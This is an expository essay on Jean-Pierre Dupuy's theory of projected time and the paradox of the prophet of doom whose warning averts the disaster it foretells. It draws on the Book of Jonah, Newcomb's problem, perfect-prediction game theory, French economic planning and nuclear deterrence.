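# Jean-Pierre Dupuy on projected time and the prophecy of doom that averts itself

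## Jonah's warning and the ordinary view of an open future

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, born in 1941, is a French philosopher who writes about catastrophes and the people who predict them. His central puzzle is about predictions of disaster that are meant to prevent it. People will act on such a prediction only if they believe it, and if they act successfully, it turns out false. Dupuy often introduces the puzzle through the Book of Jonah, a biblical story about a prophet whose prediction failed.

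In the story, God orders Jonah to go to Nineveh, a great Assyrian city, and denounce its wickedness. Jonah boards a ship for Tarshish instead. God sends a storm, the sailors reluctantly throw Jonah overboard, and a great fish swallows him and vomits him out three days later. God repeats the order. This time Jonah walks into the city and announces that in forty days Nineveh will be overthrown. The people believe him. They fast and put on sackcloth, the king leaves his throne to sit in ashes, and even the animals go without food and water. God sees that they have turned from their evil ways and spares the city, which makes Jonah so furious that he asks to die.

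On Dupuy's reading, which Shores (2022) sets out in *Diabolical Diagramming*, Jonah ran away because he foresaw that announcing one event would cause a different one, making him a false prophet. This explanation is much older than Dupuy. Tiemeyer (2017), in *Peace for Our Time*, finds it in Pirqe de-Rabbi Eliezer, a rabbinic retelling of biblical stories. In that version, God has already sent Jonah to announce the destruction of Jerusalem, Jerusalem has repented, and the Israelites have called Jonah a false prophet. He flees because he does not want foreigners to call him one too. The Bible gives this some support, since Jonah complains (4:2) that he fled because he knew God was merciful and ready to call off a punishment.

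This account of Jonah's motives is open to doubt. Isaac Abravanel, a fifteenth-century commentator, rejected it on two grounds, which Hayyim Angel reports in the Institute for Jewish Ideas and Ideals' *The Meaning of the Book of Jonah*: the Ninevites repented, so they must have taken Jonah for a true prophet, and Jonah nowhere shows any concern for his reputation. Abravanel thought Jonah was protecting Israel, which Assyria would one day attack. If Nineveh heard no warning, it would not repent, and God would destroy it first. Some three centuries earlier, Abraham ibn Ezra had argued that the people of Nineveh were sophisticated enough to know that prophets announce doom to bring about repentance, so they would not have held the failed prediction against Jonah. This objection matters more for Dupuy, because his puzzle does not depend on Jonah's motives but is harder to defend if Ibn Ezra is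 right about what a prophecy of doom is.

Dupuy also connects the puzzle to Hans Jonas (1903–1993), the German philosopher who argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* that people with modern technology have a duty to anticipate its distant consequences. Childs notes in the review *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'* that one chapter of *How to Think About Catastrophe* (2022), the English version of Dupuy's main book on the subject, is titled "Predicting the Future in Order to Change It (Jonah vs. Jonas)". The pun works better in French, where the prophet's name is also Jonas. Dupuy names a family of paradoxes after the two men in a passage from his book *The Mark of the Sacred*, quoted in Patheos' *The Jonah Paradox* (2015). Both men had to describe a catastrophe as inescapable so that people would avoid it.

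### Two kinds of prophecy

People, unlike planets, can hear a prediction about themselves and react to it. A self-fulfilling prophecy comes true because people react to it. For example, a rumour spreads that the petrol stations will run dry by the weekend, drivers queue to fill their tanks, and the stations run dry, although the usual deliveries would have been enough. A self-defeating prophecy fails because people react to it. If a local newspaper predicts a packed beach on Sunday, its readers may go elsewhere and leave the beach half empty. Jonah's announcement, if he meant it as a plain prediction, was self-defeating.

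In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, Dupuy (2020) says he wants to use the logic of self-fulfilling prophecy to solve the prophet of doom's problem, which is of the self-defeating type. To do so, he developed an unusual theory of time, which he calls projected time, where the future is fixed.

The theory grew out of work on rational choice. Dupuy trained as an engineer at the École polytechnique and the École des Mines, two elite French state technical schools. From 1982 to 1999 he led a research centre that he had founded at the École polytechnique, which worked mainly on theoretical economics and cognitive science (Schwager 2003, *Jean-Pierre Dupuy als möglicher Referenzautor*). He has also taught at Stanford. In 1992 he published a paper on Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a person chooses between boxes that a very reliable predictor has already filled based on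 its forecast of that choice. In a 2000 paper he proposed a new concept of equilibrium, which in game theory means an outcome from which no player would gain by departing alone. Both papers deal with agents whose choices someone has correctly foreseen. Dupuy extended this concern to environmental and technological disaster in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), which he wrote in the aftermath of the September 11 attacks. Michigan State University Press published the English translation twenty years later.

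### How a branching future makes sense of warnings

Dupuy calls the ordinary view of time "occurring time", or the time of history. In his 2005 conference paper *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, he draws it as a decision tree. The past is a single line, and the future branches wherever events could go more than one way, including at every free decision. Events will follow only one path through the branches. Climate scientists also draw the future this way. Shores reproduces a chart from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on which the possible paths of warming fan out to between about 1.5°C and nearly 5°C by the end of the century, depending on what governments do. Anyone who deliberates seems to assume the same picture, since there is little point in weighing options you believe are closed.

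On this view, Jonah's predicament looks like a confusion between a warning and a prediction. Suppose an engineer warns a town that the river will flood in spring. She means that it will flood if nobody raises the dyke, not that she knows what will happen. The townspeople raise the dyke and the streets stay dry. This does not refute her, because her claim was about what would happen if they did nothing. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy describes the future announced by a heeded warning as "a possible world that is, and will remain, non-actual".

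The engineer is still wrong if the river would have stayed within its banks anyway, that is, if no flood occurs on the branches that split off at the time of her warning and on which nobody touches the dyke. The conditional "should nobody act, the river will flood" must not become true merely because somebody acted, or every heeded warning would be true, including the foolish ones. So on the ordinary view, forecasters have not failed merely because people listened to them.

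The same picture also accounts for prevention. The flood has to be possible before the townspeople act, since otherwise they have no reason to spend money on a dyke. Once spring has passed without a flood, that flood can no longer happen. But it will always be true that it could have happened, so the mayor can still defend the cost of the dyke. Dupuy explains that preventing an event moves it into the class of possibilities that never become actual. On this account, the forecast does not have to match the outcome.

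Road-traffic forecasts are an everyday example of this. Bison Futé, the French traffic information service, tells drivers which days and hours to avoid. Suppose it announces heavy congestion for Saturday morning, enough families leave on Friday night instead, and the roads are clear on Saturday. Few of them would conclude that the forecasters were incompetent. Bison Futé announces what the traffic would be if drivers kept to their plans, and Dupuy agrees that this raises no logical or metaphysical problem. He adds that Bison Futé does not aim to be a prophet, because a prophet claims to announce the one future that will actually happen.

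Dupuy is less consistent about traffic than this suggests. In the 2005 paper he uses traffic warnings to illustrate prevention, but he also lists the next day's motorway traffic among the futures that experts announce as if they were "written in the stars", although everyone knows that drivers will produce that traffic. These must be two different forecasts. One gives the traffic expected if nobody changes plans, and the second gives the traffic expected after drivers have heard the forecast. A defender of occurring time can accept both, treating the second as a prediction of which branch drivers will take once they know the forecast.

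### The judge who kills future criminals

Dupuy's favourite literary case, the killer judge, is harder. The judge kills people of whom it is written that they will commit a crime, so they never commit it. In Voltaire's *Zadig* (1747), a hermit drowns a fourteen-year-old boy, then reveals himself as an angel and explains that the boy would have murdered his aunt within a year and Zadig within two. In Philip K. Dick's story "The Minority Report" (1956), the police send people to detention camps because three mutants foresee that they will commit murder. In Dupuy's retelling, a man under arrest protests that he has done nothing, and the police reply that he was going to. One officer remarks that it is not the future if they stop it from happening.

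A defender of occurring time will say that the officer is right, because the murder was one possible future, the police prevented it, and the mutants foresaw only that it would take place unless someone intervened. Dupuy argues that the case seems paradoxical because we think the prediction and the event should form a closed loop, and he concedes that such a loop makes no sense in ordinary metaphysics.

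Dick's plot even fits the branching picture rather well. The chief of the department reads a forecast that he will kill a man he has never heard of. The three mutants turn out to have given three different reports. In one he kills the man, in another he reads that forecast and changes his mind, and in the third he learns of his change of mind and kills the man after all. All three can be true if each describes what he would do given what he had read, though they contradict one another as unconditional predictions.

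The branching picture does not settle whether anyone may punish a person for a deed on a branch he never took. Zadig raises this problem when he asks the angel whether it would have been better to correct the boy and make him virtuous, which implies that the boy's future had more than two branches. Catching a murderer's arm is prevention, but drowning a child for a murder he might have been talked out of needs a moral defence that no theory of time can supply.

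### Jonas's defence of alarmists

Dupuy says that prophets of doom cannot win. If the catastrophe happens, nobody thanks them, and some people may accuse them of causing it. If it doesn't happen, people laugh at them. Jonas defended them against this ridicule in *The Imperative of Responsibility*. He wrote that people prophesy doom to avert it, and that it would be the height of injustice to mock the alarmists afterwards because things did not turn out so badly: "To have been wrong may have been their merit."

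The defence works well on the ordinary view, but it has a limit, which Jonas acknowledged with the word "may". An alarmist who averted a disaster and one who imagined it can both point to a spring without floods. Telling them apart requires evidence of what would have happened if the warning had been ignored, such as measurements of the river, or a neighbouring town that built no dyke and flooded. A catastrophe that would happen only once and to everybody leaves no unprotected town for comparison, so the dispute about whether the alarm was justified can go on indefinitely.

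Dupuy draws a stronger conclusion from Jonas's remark than Jonas did. Dupuy says that an effective prophet of doom must be a false prophet, because he knows that his public announcement will prevent the future it describes. *J.L. Austin and the Book of Jonah* (1988) contains a similar conclusion: "All good prophets are false prophets". These conclusions don't apply to the engineer, who said "if", but they do apply to a speaker who leaves it out, as Jonah did, at least in the words the Bible reports.

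### What Jonah's sentence meant

Biblical scholars have dealt with the missing "if" in several ways, and three of them bear on whether the story needs a fixed future.

The simplest reading is that Jonah's warning had an unstated condition. In Jeremiah 18:7–10, God lays down a general rule that he will relent if a nation he has threatened with destruction turns from its evil, and will take back a promise of good if the nation does evil. A lecture from Biblical eLearning applies this rule to Jonah's forty-day warning. According to *The prophecy against Nineveh*, Theodore of Mopsuestia, an early Christian commentator with a reputation for literalism, held that the Bible abridges Jonah's words and that he must have told the Ninevites more. Angel's essay reports that Malbim, a nineteenth-century rabbi, thought Jonah did leave the condition out and was still rebelling, since he ought to have openly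 offered repentance as a way out. The king tells his people to reform because God may relent, so he either took the warning as conditional or hoped it was. This reading doesn't require a fixed future. It treats Jonah like the engineer with the dyke and, much as Ibn Ezra thought, gives him no reason to be embarrassed.

Another reading depends on the Hebrew verb. Jonah's whole message is five words long, and its last word, *nehpakhet*, is a participle that can mean either "overthrown", which is the fate of Sodom in Genesis, or "turned around", which is what the Ninevites did when they changed their ways, as a note to *Jonah the Anti-Prophet* (2026) points out. If both senses count, Jonah's sentence was true whether the city fell or reformed, and it would have been false only if Nineveh had been standing and as wicked as ever on the forty-first day. The ambiguous sentence does not need a fixed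 future either, since it covers both outcomes that matter. But it also fits a fixed future. If God knew all along that the city would turn around, and that it would do so because Jonah spoke, then the prophecy was self-fulfilling, which is close to what Dupuy is looking for. However, the Ninevites fasted because they feared ruin, so the prophecy that they would turn around came true only because they took it to mean that the city would be destroyed.

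The remaining reading is that God merely postponed the destruction. Nineveh did fall, in 612 BCE, and Tiemeyer argues that the first readers of Jonah, who probably lived after that date, could not have read the story without thinking of it. The book of Nahum, which stands close to Jonah in the Bible, announces the city's ruin with no reprieve. In two of the major manuscripts of the book of Tobit (14:4), Tobit sends his son to Media because he believes Jonah's prophecy of Nineveh's overthrow. A third names Nahum instead, and scholars commonly think that version is older. Some interpreters find the same message in the last line of the book of Jonah, where God seems to ask whether he should not care about so great a city. The Hebrew has no word to mark a question, and Guillaume (2006), in *The End of Jonah is the Beginning of Wisdom*, reads the line as a statement that God will not spare the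 city. Cook (2019), in *Who knows?*, notes that several scholars share this reading and that others resist it, because it would make little sense for the story to end with a God who does not care about people who repent.

Only the postponement reading can require a fixed future, and only in its strict form. Many interpreters suppose that the Ninevites relapsed and that God then judged them afresh. That gives two threats and two outcomes, each dependent on what the Ninevites did, and the tree of branches can represent both. The strict form holds that the fall of Nineveh was settled from the start and that repentance could change only the date. Tiemeyer compares the Jonah of Abravanel's commentary to Oedipus, who tried to escape his fate and failed. Nineveh's fall in 612 BC does not by itself establish the strict form. The fall was fixed for later readers because it lay in their past, but it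 does not follow that it was already fixed in the eighth century, when the story takes place. The strict form also gives up the forty days, which were part of Jonah's announcement.

In the introduction to *The War That Must Not Occur*, Dupuy objects to the idea of an open future. He argues that if a catastrophe is merely possible, it is equally possible that it won't happen, so the prospect of it doesn't make people want to prevent it badly enough.

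## Projected time: a fixed future that present action brings about

Dupuy finds a good description of this half-belief in Henri Bergson (1859–1941), the French philosopher of time. Until August 1914, Bergson had thought of a war with Germany as "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible". When he learned that Germany had declared war, he was shaken, but he also felt a kind of admiration for how simply something so terrible had passed from an abstract idea into fact. Dupuy compares this with September 11, 2001, when people said that the worst horror had now become possible. The common-sense objection is that if it happened, it must have been possible already.

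Bergson answered that objection in his essay "The Possible and the Real". He recalls being asked during the war what the great play of tomorrow would be like, and replying that if he knew, he would write it. The questioner seemed to think that the play already existed as a possibility and that a philosopher might have access to it. Bergson told him that the play was not yet possible, but that once somebody had written it, it would have been possible all along. When something new appears, we project its image into the past, so Bergson called the possible the mirage of the present in the past.

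Dupuy adopts this backward look and strengthens it. Before a catastrophe occurs, he writes, it can fail to occur, but once it occurs, "it begins to have always been necessary". From then on, a world without the catastrophe, which had been possible, has always been impossible. Dupuy admits some hesitation about applying a remark on artists to destruction, but he thinks the terrorists, too, created the possible along with the real.

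Bergson would have rejected much of this. He wrote about possibility, not necessity, and he thought the future was open. He suggested that time might be the indeterminacy in things, since time would have no effect in a world whose later states could be calculated in advance. He called it an illusion to believe that today already contains the image of tomorrow. He also thought it absurd to foretell a truly new event, because anyone who had foreseen *Hamlet* in full would have been Shakespeare. He allowed that *Hamlet* was possible beforehand in the weak sense that no insurmountable obstacle stood in its way. The builders of a dyke need only this weak sense of possibility, so one can accept Bergson's essay without giving up occurring time, the ordinary view on which the future branches.

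Dupuy can reply that he isn't trying to describe time as it is. As Shores reports in *Diabolical Diagramming*, Dupuy asks only that a metaphysics be consistent and useful, and he cites the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who said we may choose a non-Euclidean geometry because it is more convenient, not because it is truer. On those terms, Dupuy may deliberately adopt what Bergson called an illusion, but he can't then cite Bergson as evidence that the future is fixed.

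His debt to Diodorus Cronus, a Greek logician of around 300 BC, is more direct. Diodorus's Master Argument concerns three claims that cannot all be true:

- Every truth about the past is necessary.
- Nothing impossible follows from something possible.
- Some things are possible although they are not true and never will be.

Diodorus gave up the third claim and concluded that only what is or will be the case is possible. Dupuy says the same about projected time. In a note to his 2005 paper, he says he had to find a new solution to the Master Argument, but he does not explain it there. His solution probably involves the first claim as well, because in projected time the past could have been different in a way that Diodorus did not allow. Dupuy therefore takes from Diodorus the idea that there are no unrealised possibilities, but he does not use the Master Argument to prove it.

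### A loop instead of a tree

In projected time there is only one future, and any event that does not belong to the present or to that future is impossible. Dupuy draws projected time as a loop between past and future, in which people act on their expectation of the future and their actions cause the future. The loop closes at a fixed point, where the future they cause is the one they expected.

A prophet in Dupuy's secular sense looks for the fixed point. She has to work out how people will react to her prediction, and announce only a future that will still happen given that reaction. Dupuy notices an odd mixture of fatalism and willpower in this role. The biblical prophets described events as already written, but they also spoke to have an effect. He finds the same mixture in Marxism.

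The idea that people cause a fixed future sounds contradictory. Dupuy answers this by separating causation from counterfactual dependence. One event depends counterfactually on another if it would have been different had the other been different. Shores, writing in Ankara, gives an example. If he had been in New York at that moment, he could not have been in Ankara a second earlier, since nobody travels that fast. So his earlier location depends counterfactually on his later one, even though the later one did not cause it.

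The two kinds of time differ in what a person should hold constant when she imagines acting differently now:

| If she acted differently now | Occurring time | Projected time |
|---|---|---|
| Would the past have been different? | No | Yes |
| Would the future be different? | Yes | No |

In both kinds of time, the present causes the future and never the past. Dupuy illustrates the fixed future with Oedipus. Oedipus and his parents tried to escape the prophecy that he would kill his father and marry his mother, but it still came true.

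Shores asks how the future can be caused by the present without depending on it counterfactually. This happens in ordinary cases. Suppose an assassin shoots a king while a second assassin stands ready to fire if the first misses. The first shot causes the king's death, but he would have died without it. Oedipus's fate may work like this, if the gods always have another way to bring about the same end. But most events have no such backup cause, and Dupuy gives no general reason to think that another cause would always produce the same outcome.

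### Newcomb's problem

Dupuy developed these ideas while working on Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about a player and two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it foresaw that she would take that box alone. She knows all this, and that the predictor is very reliable.

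The case for taking one box is that the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen her choice. If she takes one box, she can expect $1,000,000, and if she takes both, she can expect $1,000. If the predictor is right with probability *p* whichever choice she makes, one box is worth $1,000,000 × *p* on average, and two boxes are worth $1,000,000 × (1 − *p*) + $1,000. One box is better as soon as *p* is above 50.05%, so the predictor only needs to be slightly better than chance.

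The case for taking both boxes is that the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and nothing she does now can change that. If it is there, she gets $1,001,000 by taking both and $1,000,000 by taking only the opaque one. If it isn't, she gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking only the opaque one. Taking both therefore leaves her $1,000 better off in either case.

Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015) argue in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* that a player who takes both boxes and a player who takes one are both rational but disagree about counterfactuals. The first holds the past fixed, as in occurring time. She finds $1,000 and thinks that if she had taken one box, the prediction would have been the same and she would have received nothing. The second lets the past vary with her choice, as in projected time, though she does not believe she can change it. She finds $1,000,000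 and thinks that if she had taken both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would have found only $1,000.

Fourny (2017), in *On the Importance of Correlations in Rational Choice*, compares the two assumptions to rival axioms of geometry, either of which a person may adopt. This seems too permissive, because whether the prediction would have been different depends partly on how the predictor works. *Nashian game theory is incompatible with quantum physics* (2021), by Michal Baczyk and Ghislain Fourny, gives a more informative account, in which a different choice would have resulted from a different chain of earlier events, so a predictor that examined those events would have made a different prediction. A two-boxer can accept this and still say that she should compare her options while holding the earlier events fixed. Philosophers have not settled which comparison a person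 should use to decide.

According to *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), the player must also have plenty of time to think after the predictor has irrevocably set up the boxes. If she thinks earlier, her thinking may causally influence the prediction, and then even someone who cares only about causes has a reason to become a one-boxer.

Another difficulty is that Fourny's 2017 note treats counterfactual dependence as statistical correlation, which is symmetric and has no direction in time. But a falling barometer is correlated with a coming storm, and forcing the needle down wouldn't bring rain. A symmetric relation also doesn't fit Dupuy's scheme, in which the past depends on the present but the future doesn't. In *Spacetime games subsume causal contextuality scenarios*, Fourny (2024) says that statistical and counterfactual independence are distinct, though related in subtle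 ways.

### The baker and the customer

The assurance game has two players who care about the result, Peter and Mary, whereas Newcomb's problem has only one. Peter moves first. He can end the game, which gives both of them 0, or trust Mary. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or exploit him, which gives him −1 and her 2. In Fourny's version, Peter is a baker who decides whether to hand over a loaf, and Mary is a customer who then decides whether to pay.

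Game theorists usually solve such a game by backward induction, which starts with the last move. Once Mary has the loaf, she prefers 2 to 1, so she won't pay. Peter can work this out, and he prefers 0 to −1, so he keeps the loaf. The result is (0,0), although both would have preferred (1,1).

Under perfect prediction, the players assume that they all know the outcome in advance, and that they would have known any other outcome just as well. They then look for an outcome that this knowledge would not upset:

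1. Suppose that everyone foresees (−1,2). Peter would rather have 0, so he ends the game and (−1,2) never happens. Nobody can correctly predict it, and the players discard it.
2. Peter now compares what is left. He gets 0 if he ends the game, and trusting Mary can only lead to (1,1). He trusts her.
3. Mary has discarded the option of exploiting him, so she pays. The outcome is (1,1), and foreseeing it gives Peter no reason to do anything else.

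Fourny and his co-authors argue that the first step needs only the conditional that Peter would end the game if he foresaw (−1,2). This conditional can be true even though Peter does not foresee (−1,2) and never ends the game, so the step does not depend on his actually ending it.

This procedure also suggests a more modest meaning for "fixed future" than the one in the story of Oedipus. The players take one outcome at a time as given and ask whether people who knew it was coming would still produce it. They hold that outcome fixed during the test, and the earlier moves have to adjust to it. Fourny describes the result in *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) as the only outcome that is immune to its own prediction.

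Mary's position is stranger than that of the player in Newcomb's problem, though, because she already has the bread. The player's opaque box is still closed, so taking it alone is at least good evidence that it contains money. If Mary believes that Peter is an excellent but fallible predictor, she can conclude that he got it wrong this time and leave without paying. She must be certain that he foresaw her choice for his prediction to give her a reason to pay, whereas a predictor barely better than chance is enough to justify taking one box. Fourny and colleagues require only that the players believe prediction is perfect, whether or not it is, but this is still a lot to ask of someone who already has the bread.

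Fourny points out that many people do pay when nobody would punish them for leaving, and he counts this in favour of the theory. This is weak evidence, because honest customers may feel guilty about stealing or want to come back tomorrow, in which case 2 is the wrong payoff for Mary if she doesn't pay. The theory may do better as ethics. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny 2017) includes a Kantian-style rule from Dupuy, which amounts to never doing what you could not have done if others had seen it coming. A customer who plans to leave without paying for the bread breaks this rule, because a baker who knew her plan would never have handed it over.

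### What the theorems cover

Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy call the outcome that survives this procedure the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium. Dupuy had conjectured in 2000 that this equilibrium always exists, is unique, and is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. The three proved this for finite games in which the players move in turn, know every earlier move, are never indifferent between two outcomes, and face no chance events. They wrote the proof for two players and say it extends easily to more.

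Switching from backward induction to perfect prediction leaves one player worse off in some games, even though the outcome is Pareto optimal, but in others the gain is large. Suppose a referee puts dollars on a table one at a time, up to five, and Peter and Mary take turns either to grab the pot and end the game or to let it grow. By backward induction, Peter grabs the first dollar. Under perfect prediction, Mary can't take the pot at two dollars, because Peter would have foreseen it and taken the first dollar himself. For the same reason she can't take it at four. So the pot grows to five dollars and Peter takes it.

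The authors also claim a philosophical advantage for the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium, which needs no assumptions about how anyone would behave at points in the game that rational players never reach. Backward induction requires a theorist to say what rational players would do at those points, and game theorists have argued for decades about whether this makes sense.

For games in normal form, where the players choose simultaneously and a table lists the results, Fourny defined a counterpart called the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium, but its existence is not guaranteed. A game never has more than one, and it is Pareto-optimal when it exists. In the prisoner's dilemma it exists, and both players cooperate. It does not exist when two friends want above all to meet but prefer different cafés. The procedure for finding the equilibrium first rules out the outcomes in which they miss each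 other. Each friend can then secure the better of the two remaining outcomes by going to his own favourite café, so each rules out meeting at the other's favourite, and no outcome is left. For such games, there is no prediction that perfectly transparent players could all know and still carry out.

Fourny (2019), in *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime*, extends the theory to games in which players do not know all the earlier moves. He again proves that there is at most one equilibrium, but not that one always exists. Since then he has mostly applied the idea to quantum physics, treating an experiment as a game between the observers and the universe. Experiments violate the Bell inequalities, limits that should hold if no influence travels faster than light and if physicists choose their measurements independently of what they measure. Most physicists give up the first assumption, but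 Fourny gives up the second. Pauschitz, Moseley and Fourny (2026), in *Extending quantum theory with AI-assisted deterministic game theory*, trained a neural network to find payoffs for a game with two observers, two settings each and two possible results. The simulated game violated a Bell inequality and came close to the quantum statistics. But the network was trained to match those statistics, so the result mainly shows that such a model can be built. It isn't evidence that people reason, or ought to reason, in projected time.

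### French planning under Pierre Massé

Dupuy's best example of projected time in practice is French economic planning as conceived by Pierre Massé, who headed the national planning commission from 1959 to 1966. The economist Roger Guesnerie, whom Dupuy quotes, wrote that the planners used consultation and research to form a picture of the future that was "sufficiently optimistic to be desirable" and credible enough to make people act in ways that would bring it about.

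Suppose the planners announce growth of 5%. Steelmakers build new furnaces because they expect carmakers to expand, carmakers open new plants because they expect cheap steel, and the economy grows by 5%. If the planners had announced 2%, firms would have held back and growth would have been 2%. If they had announced 8%, firms would have tried to expand, run out of workers, and managed only 5%. The forecasts of 2% and 5% are therefore fixed points, but 8% is not. In Guesnerie's terms, 8% is not "credible", and 5% is more "desirable" than 2%. Unlike the players in the theorem, the planners may have several self-fulfilling forecasts to choose from, and they can't decide which one to announce from the logic of the loop alone.

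Dupuy exaggerates when he says that Guesnerie's description makes sense only in projected time. A defender of occurring time can describe the plan as a set of branches. Each firm would invest if it expected the others to, and the planners picked a branch on which all those expectations would be correct. Dupuy notes that the description reflects the spirit of rational expectations, a standard idea in economics that does not require a fixed future. The example does illustrate the attitude he has in mind well, because the firms treated the forecast as the future and made it come true by planning around it. They could do so comfortably because they wanted the growth the planners had announced, while a prophet of doom announces something that people will try to stop.

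## Can a catastrophe be the fixed future?

Dupuy illustrates this difficulty with a parable by Günther Anders (1902–1992), a German philosopher who wrote about the catastrophes of the twentieth century. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that never comes. He puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only a man mourning his wife or child may wear, and walks into the city. People ask who has died, and he tells them that they have. When they ask when, he says, "Tomorrow." That evening a carpenter knocks at Noah's workshop and offers to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false".

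The carpenter tries to prove Noah wrong because he believes him. If the deaths Noah announced belong to a fixed future, the carpenter cannot prevent them, but if he does prevent them, then what Noah announced was not the future. Dupuy calls this the paradox of doomsaying.

The parable poses an easier problem than the one Dupuy wants to solve, because an ark does not stop a flood. The carpenter can treat the flood as fixed and only the deaths as avoidable. Dupuy wants to prevent the catastrophe itself. But if everyone expects a catastrophe and succeeds in preventing it, the prediction turns out to be false, so the catastrophe cannot be the fixed point, as Dupuy concedes in his 2005 paper.

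### Barring an accident

His solution reverses the aim of the French planners. The prophet needs an image of a future repulsive and credible enough to make people prevent it. Dupuy sees that this maxim refutes itself, so he adds "barring an accident". People will prevent the catastrophe unless something goes wrong, and because something could, the catastrophe remains a prospect.

Dupuy gives the catastrophic accident a small probability, ε (epsilon), and claims that deterrence works with probability 1 − ε because it fails with probability ε. By "because" he means that the possibility of failure makes deterrence work, not just that the two probabilities add up to one. If ε were zero, the future would contain nothing to fear, so people would relax and the catastrophe would no longer deter them.

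A small model, which is not Dupuy's own, makes the claim easier to check. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe that a forecaster announces, and let *f*(*p*) be the probability after people react. If she announces zero, nobody does anything and the catastrophe is certain, so *f*(0) = 1. If she announces anything above zero, people do everything they can and only the accident remains, so *f*(*p*) = ε. An announcement is a fixed point if *f*(*p*) = *p*.

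| Announced probability | Result if ε = 0.01 | Result if ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 |

With ε = 0.01, the only correct announcement is 1%. With ε = 0, every announcement is wrong, because people eliminate any risk she announces and cause the catastrophe if she announces none. So the model supports Dupuy's distinction between a tiny ε and an ε of zero.

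Economists had worked on this kind of problem half a century earlier. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked in *The Predictability of Social Events* whether a forecaster can publish a correct prediction when people will react to it. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election polls that year. Suppose a poll gives a candidate 60%, her supporters stay home because they think she is safe, and she gets 52%. A pollster who knows how voters react can look for a figure that stays correct after they have read it. Such a figure always exists if the result varies continuously with the published figure. On a graph of the result against the published figure, both running from 0 to 100%, the curve cannot start below the diagonal or end above it, so an unbroken curve must meet the diagonal, where the two figures are equal.

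The model with ε = 0 has no fixed point because its curve has a jump. The resulting risk drops from 1 to 0 as soon as the announced risk rises above zero, which means that people work as hard against a risk of one in a billion as against certain doom. Real people don't do this. Suppose instead that their effort grows in proportion to the announced risk, so that *f*(*p*) = 1 − 0.99*p*. Announcing certain catastrophe still reduces the risk to 1%, but the announced risk now equals the resulting risk only at about 50%. Even if people would respond perfectly to certain doom, so that *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, there is a fixed point at exactly 50%. Dupuy's requirement that ε be above zero therefore holds only under some assumptions about how people react.

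The proportional case is also uncomfortable for anyone who wants prophets to be truthful. An accurate forecaster leaves humanity with a 50% risk of catastrophe, while one who falsely announces certain doom cuts the risk to 1%. Dupuy was trying to avoid this result when he invented projected time.

Another realistic reaction is to ignore any risk below 5% and do all one can about larger ones, which leaves only the 1% chance of an accident. The forecaster then cannot correctly announce 1%, because people will ignore it and the catastrophe will happen. Nor can she correctly announce 5% or more, because people will act and the risk will fall to 1%. Dupuy wants ε to be very small, but it also has to be large enough to frighten people.

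### What Dupuy adds to an ordinary risk

The fixed point in this model is a probability, and a defender of occurring time would accept everything in the model. The future branches, the catastrophe lies on a branch with a 1% chance, and a forecast of 1% is correct whichever branch becomes actual.

Dupuy expressly rejects this reading. Projected time has no branches, he says, so the accident is actual, not merely possible, and belongs to the future "rather like a slip of the pen" belongs to a text. He compares the fixed point to a superposition in quantum mechanics, where a particle can be in a combination of two states. The catastrophe occurs in one of the fixed point's two states but not in the other. He also distinguishes uncertainty, which concerns what we know, from indeterminacy, which concerns how things are, and he thinks the future is indeterminate.

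But a chance can be objective in branching time too. Many physicists think nothing in a radioactive atom determines when it will decay, and they can draw this as a tree without attributing the uncertainty to ignorance. Experiments also give physicists grounds for distinguishing a superposition from a simple chance of one state or the other. When a particle can take two routes to a screen, it may never land on certain spots that it could reach if either route were the only one open. Dupuy would need a comparable effect that the catastrophe and its absence produce together and that two branches could not produce.

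He comes closest in an essay on nuclear strategy for the journal Inference, whose editors translated and adapted it. He writes that the fixed future includes both war, which allows deterrence to work, and peace, which means the adversaries are not bound to destroy each other. This describes the mixture of fear and hope that deterrence requires, but if the future branches, people can also fear one branch and hope for another. An essay in The Philosophical Salon adopts this superposition of war and peace and adds that only one of the two states will become actual. If so, the other is a way things could have gone but did not, which is all that a defender of occurring time means by an unrealised branch.

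In a note to the introduction of *The War That Must Not Occur* (2023), Dupuy says that probability "has no validity here" and writes instead of a catastrophe's degree of future necessity. His rule is to concentrate on the worst outcome, however small that degree is. This position is hard to reconcile with the 2005 paper, where the whole solution is a statement about the probabilities ε and 1 − ε. Without them, the solution is reduced to the claim that the catastrophe is necessary and yet might not occur.

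### Why anyone would believe a nuclear threat

Nuclear deterrence is Dupuy's main case, and it gives him a better reason for wanting the accident to be real. Under mutually assured destruction, each nuclear power threatens to answer a first strike with devastating retaliation. If the threat works perfectly, nobody ever carries it out, which raises the question of why anybody believes it.

Dupuy (2021), in *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, gives two reasons for doubt. One is that retaliation would be irrational. A leader who has lost part of the country to a first strike would only lose the rest by striking back, and the attacker knows this. Dupuy gave an example in a talk at a colloquium of the French bishops' conference in December 2024 (proceedings published as *Apocalypse now*, Wintzer, Salamito and colleagues, 2024). He said that the former French president Valéry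 Giscard d'Estaing had admitted he would never have pressed the button. Richard Nixon's answer to this problem was to seem mad. He told his chief of staff that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war.

The other ground is that deterrence normally needs some failures. Criminal law deters burglars partly because some people burgle anyway and others see them go to prison. Nuclear powers have no such demonstrations, and even one would be a catastrophe.

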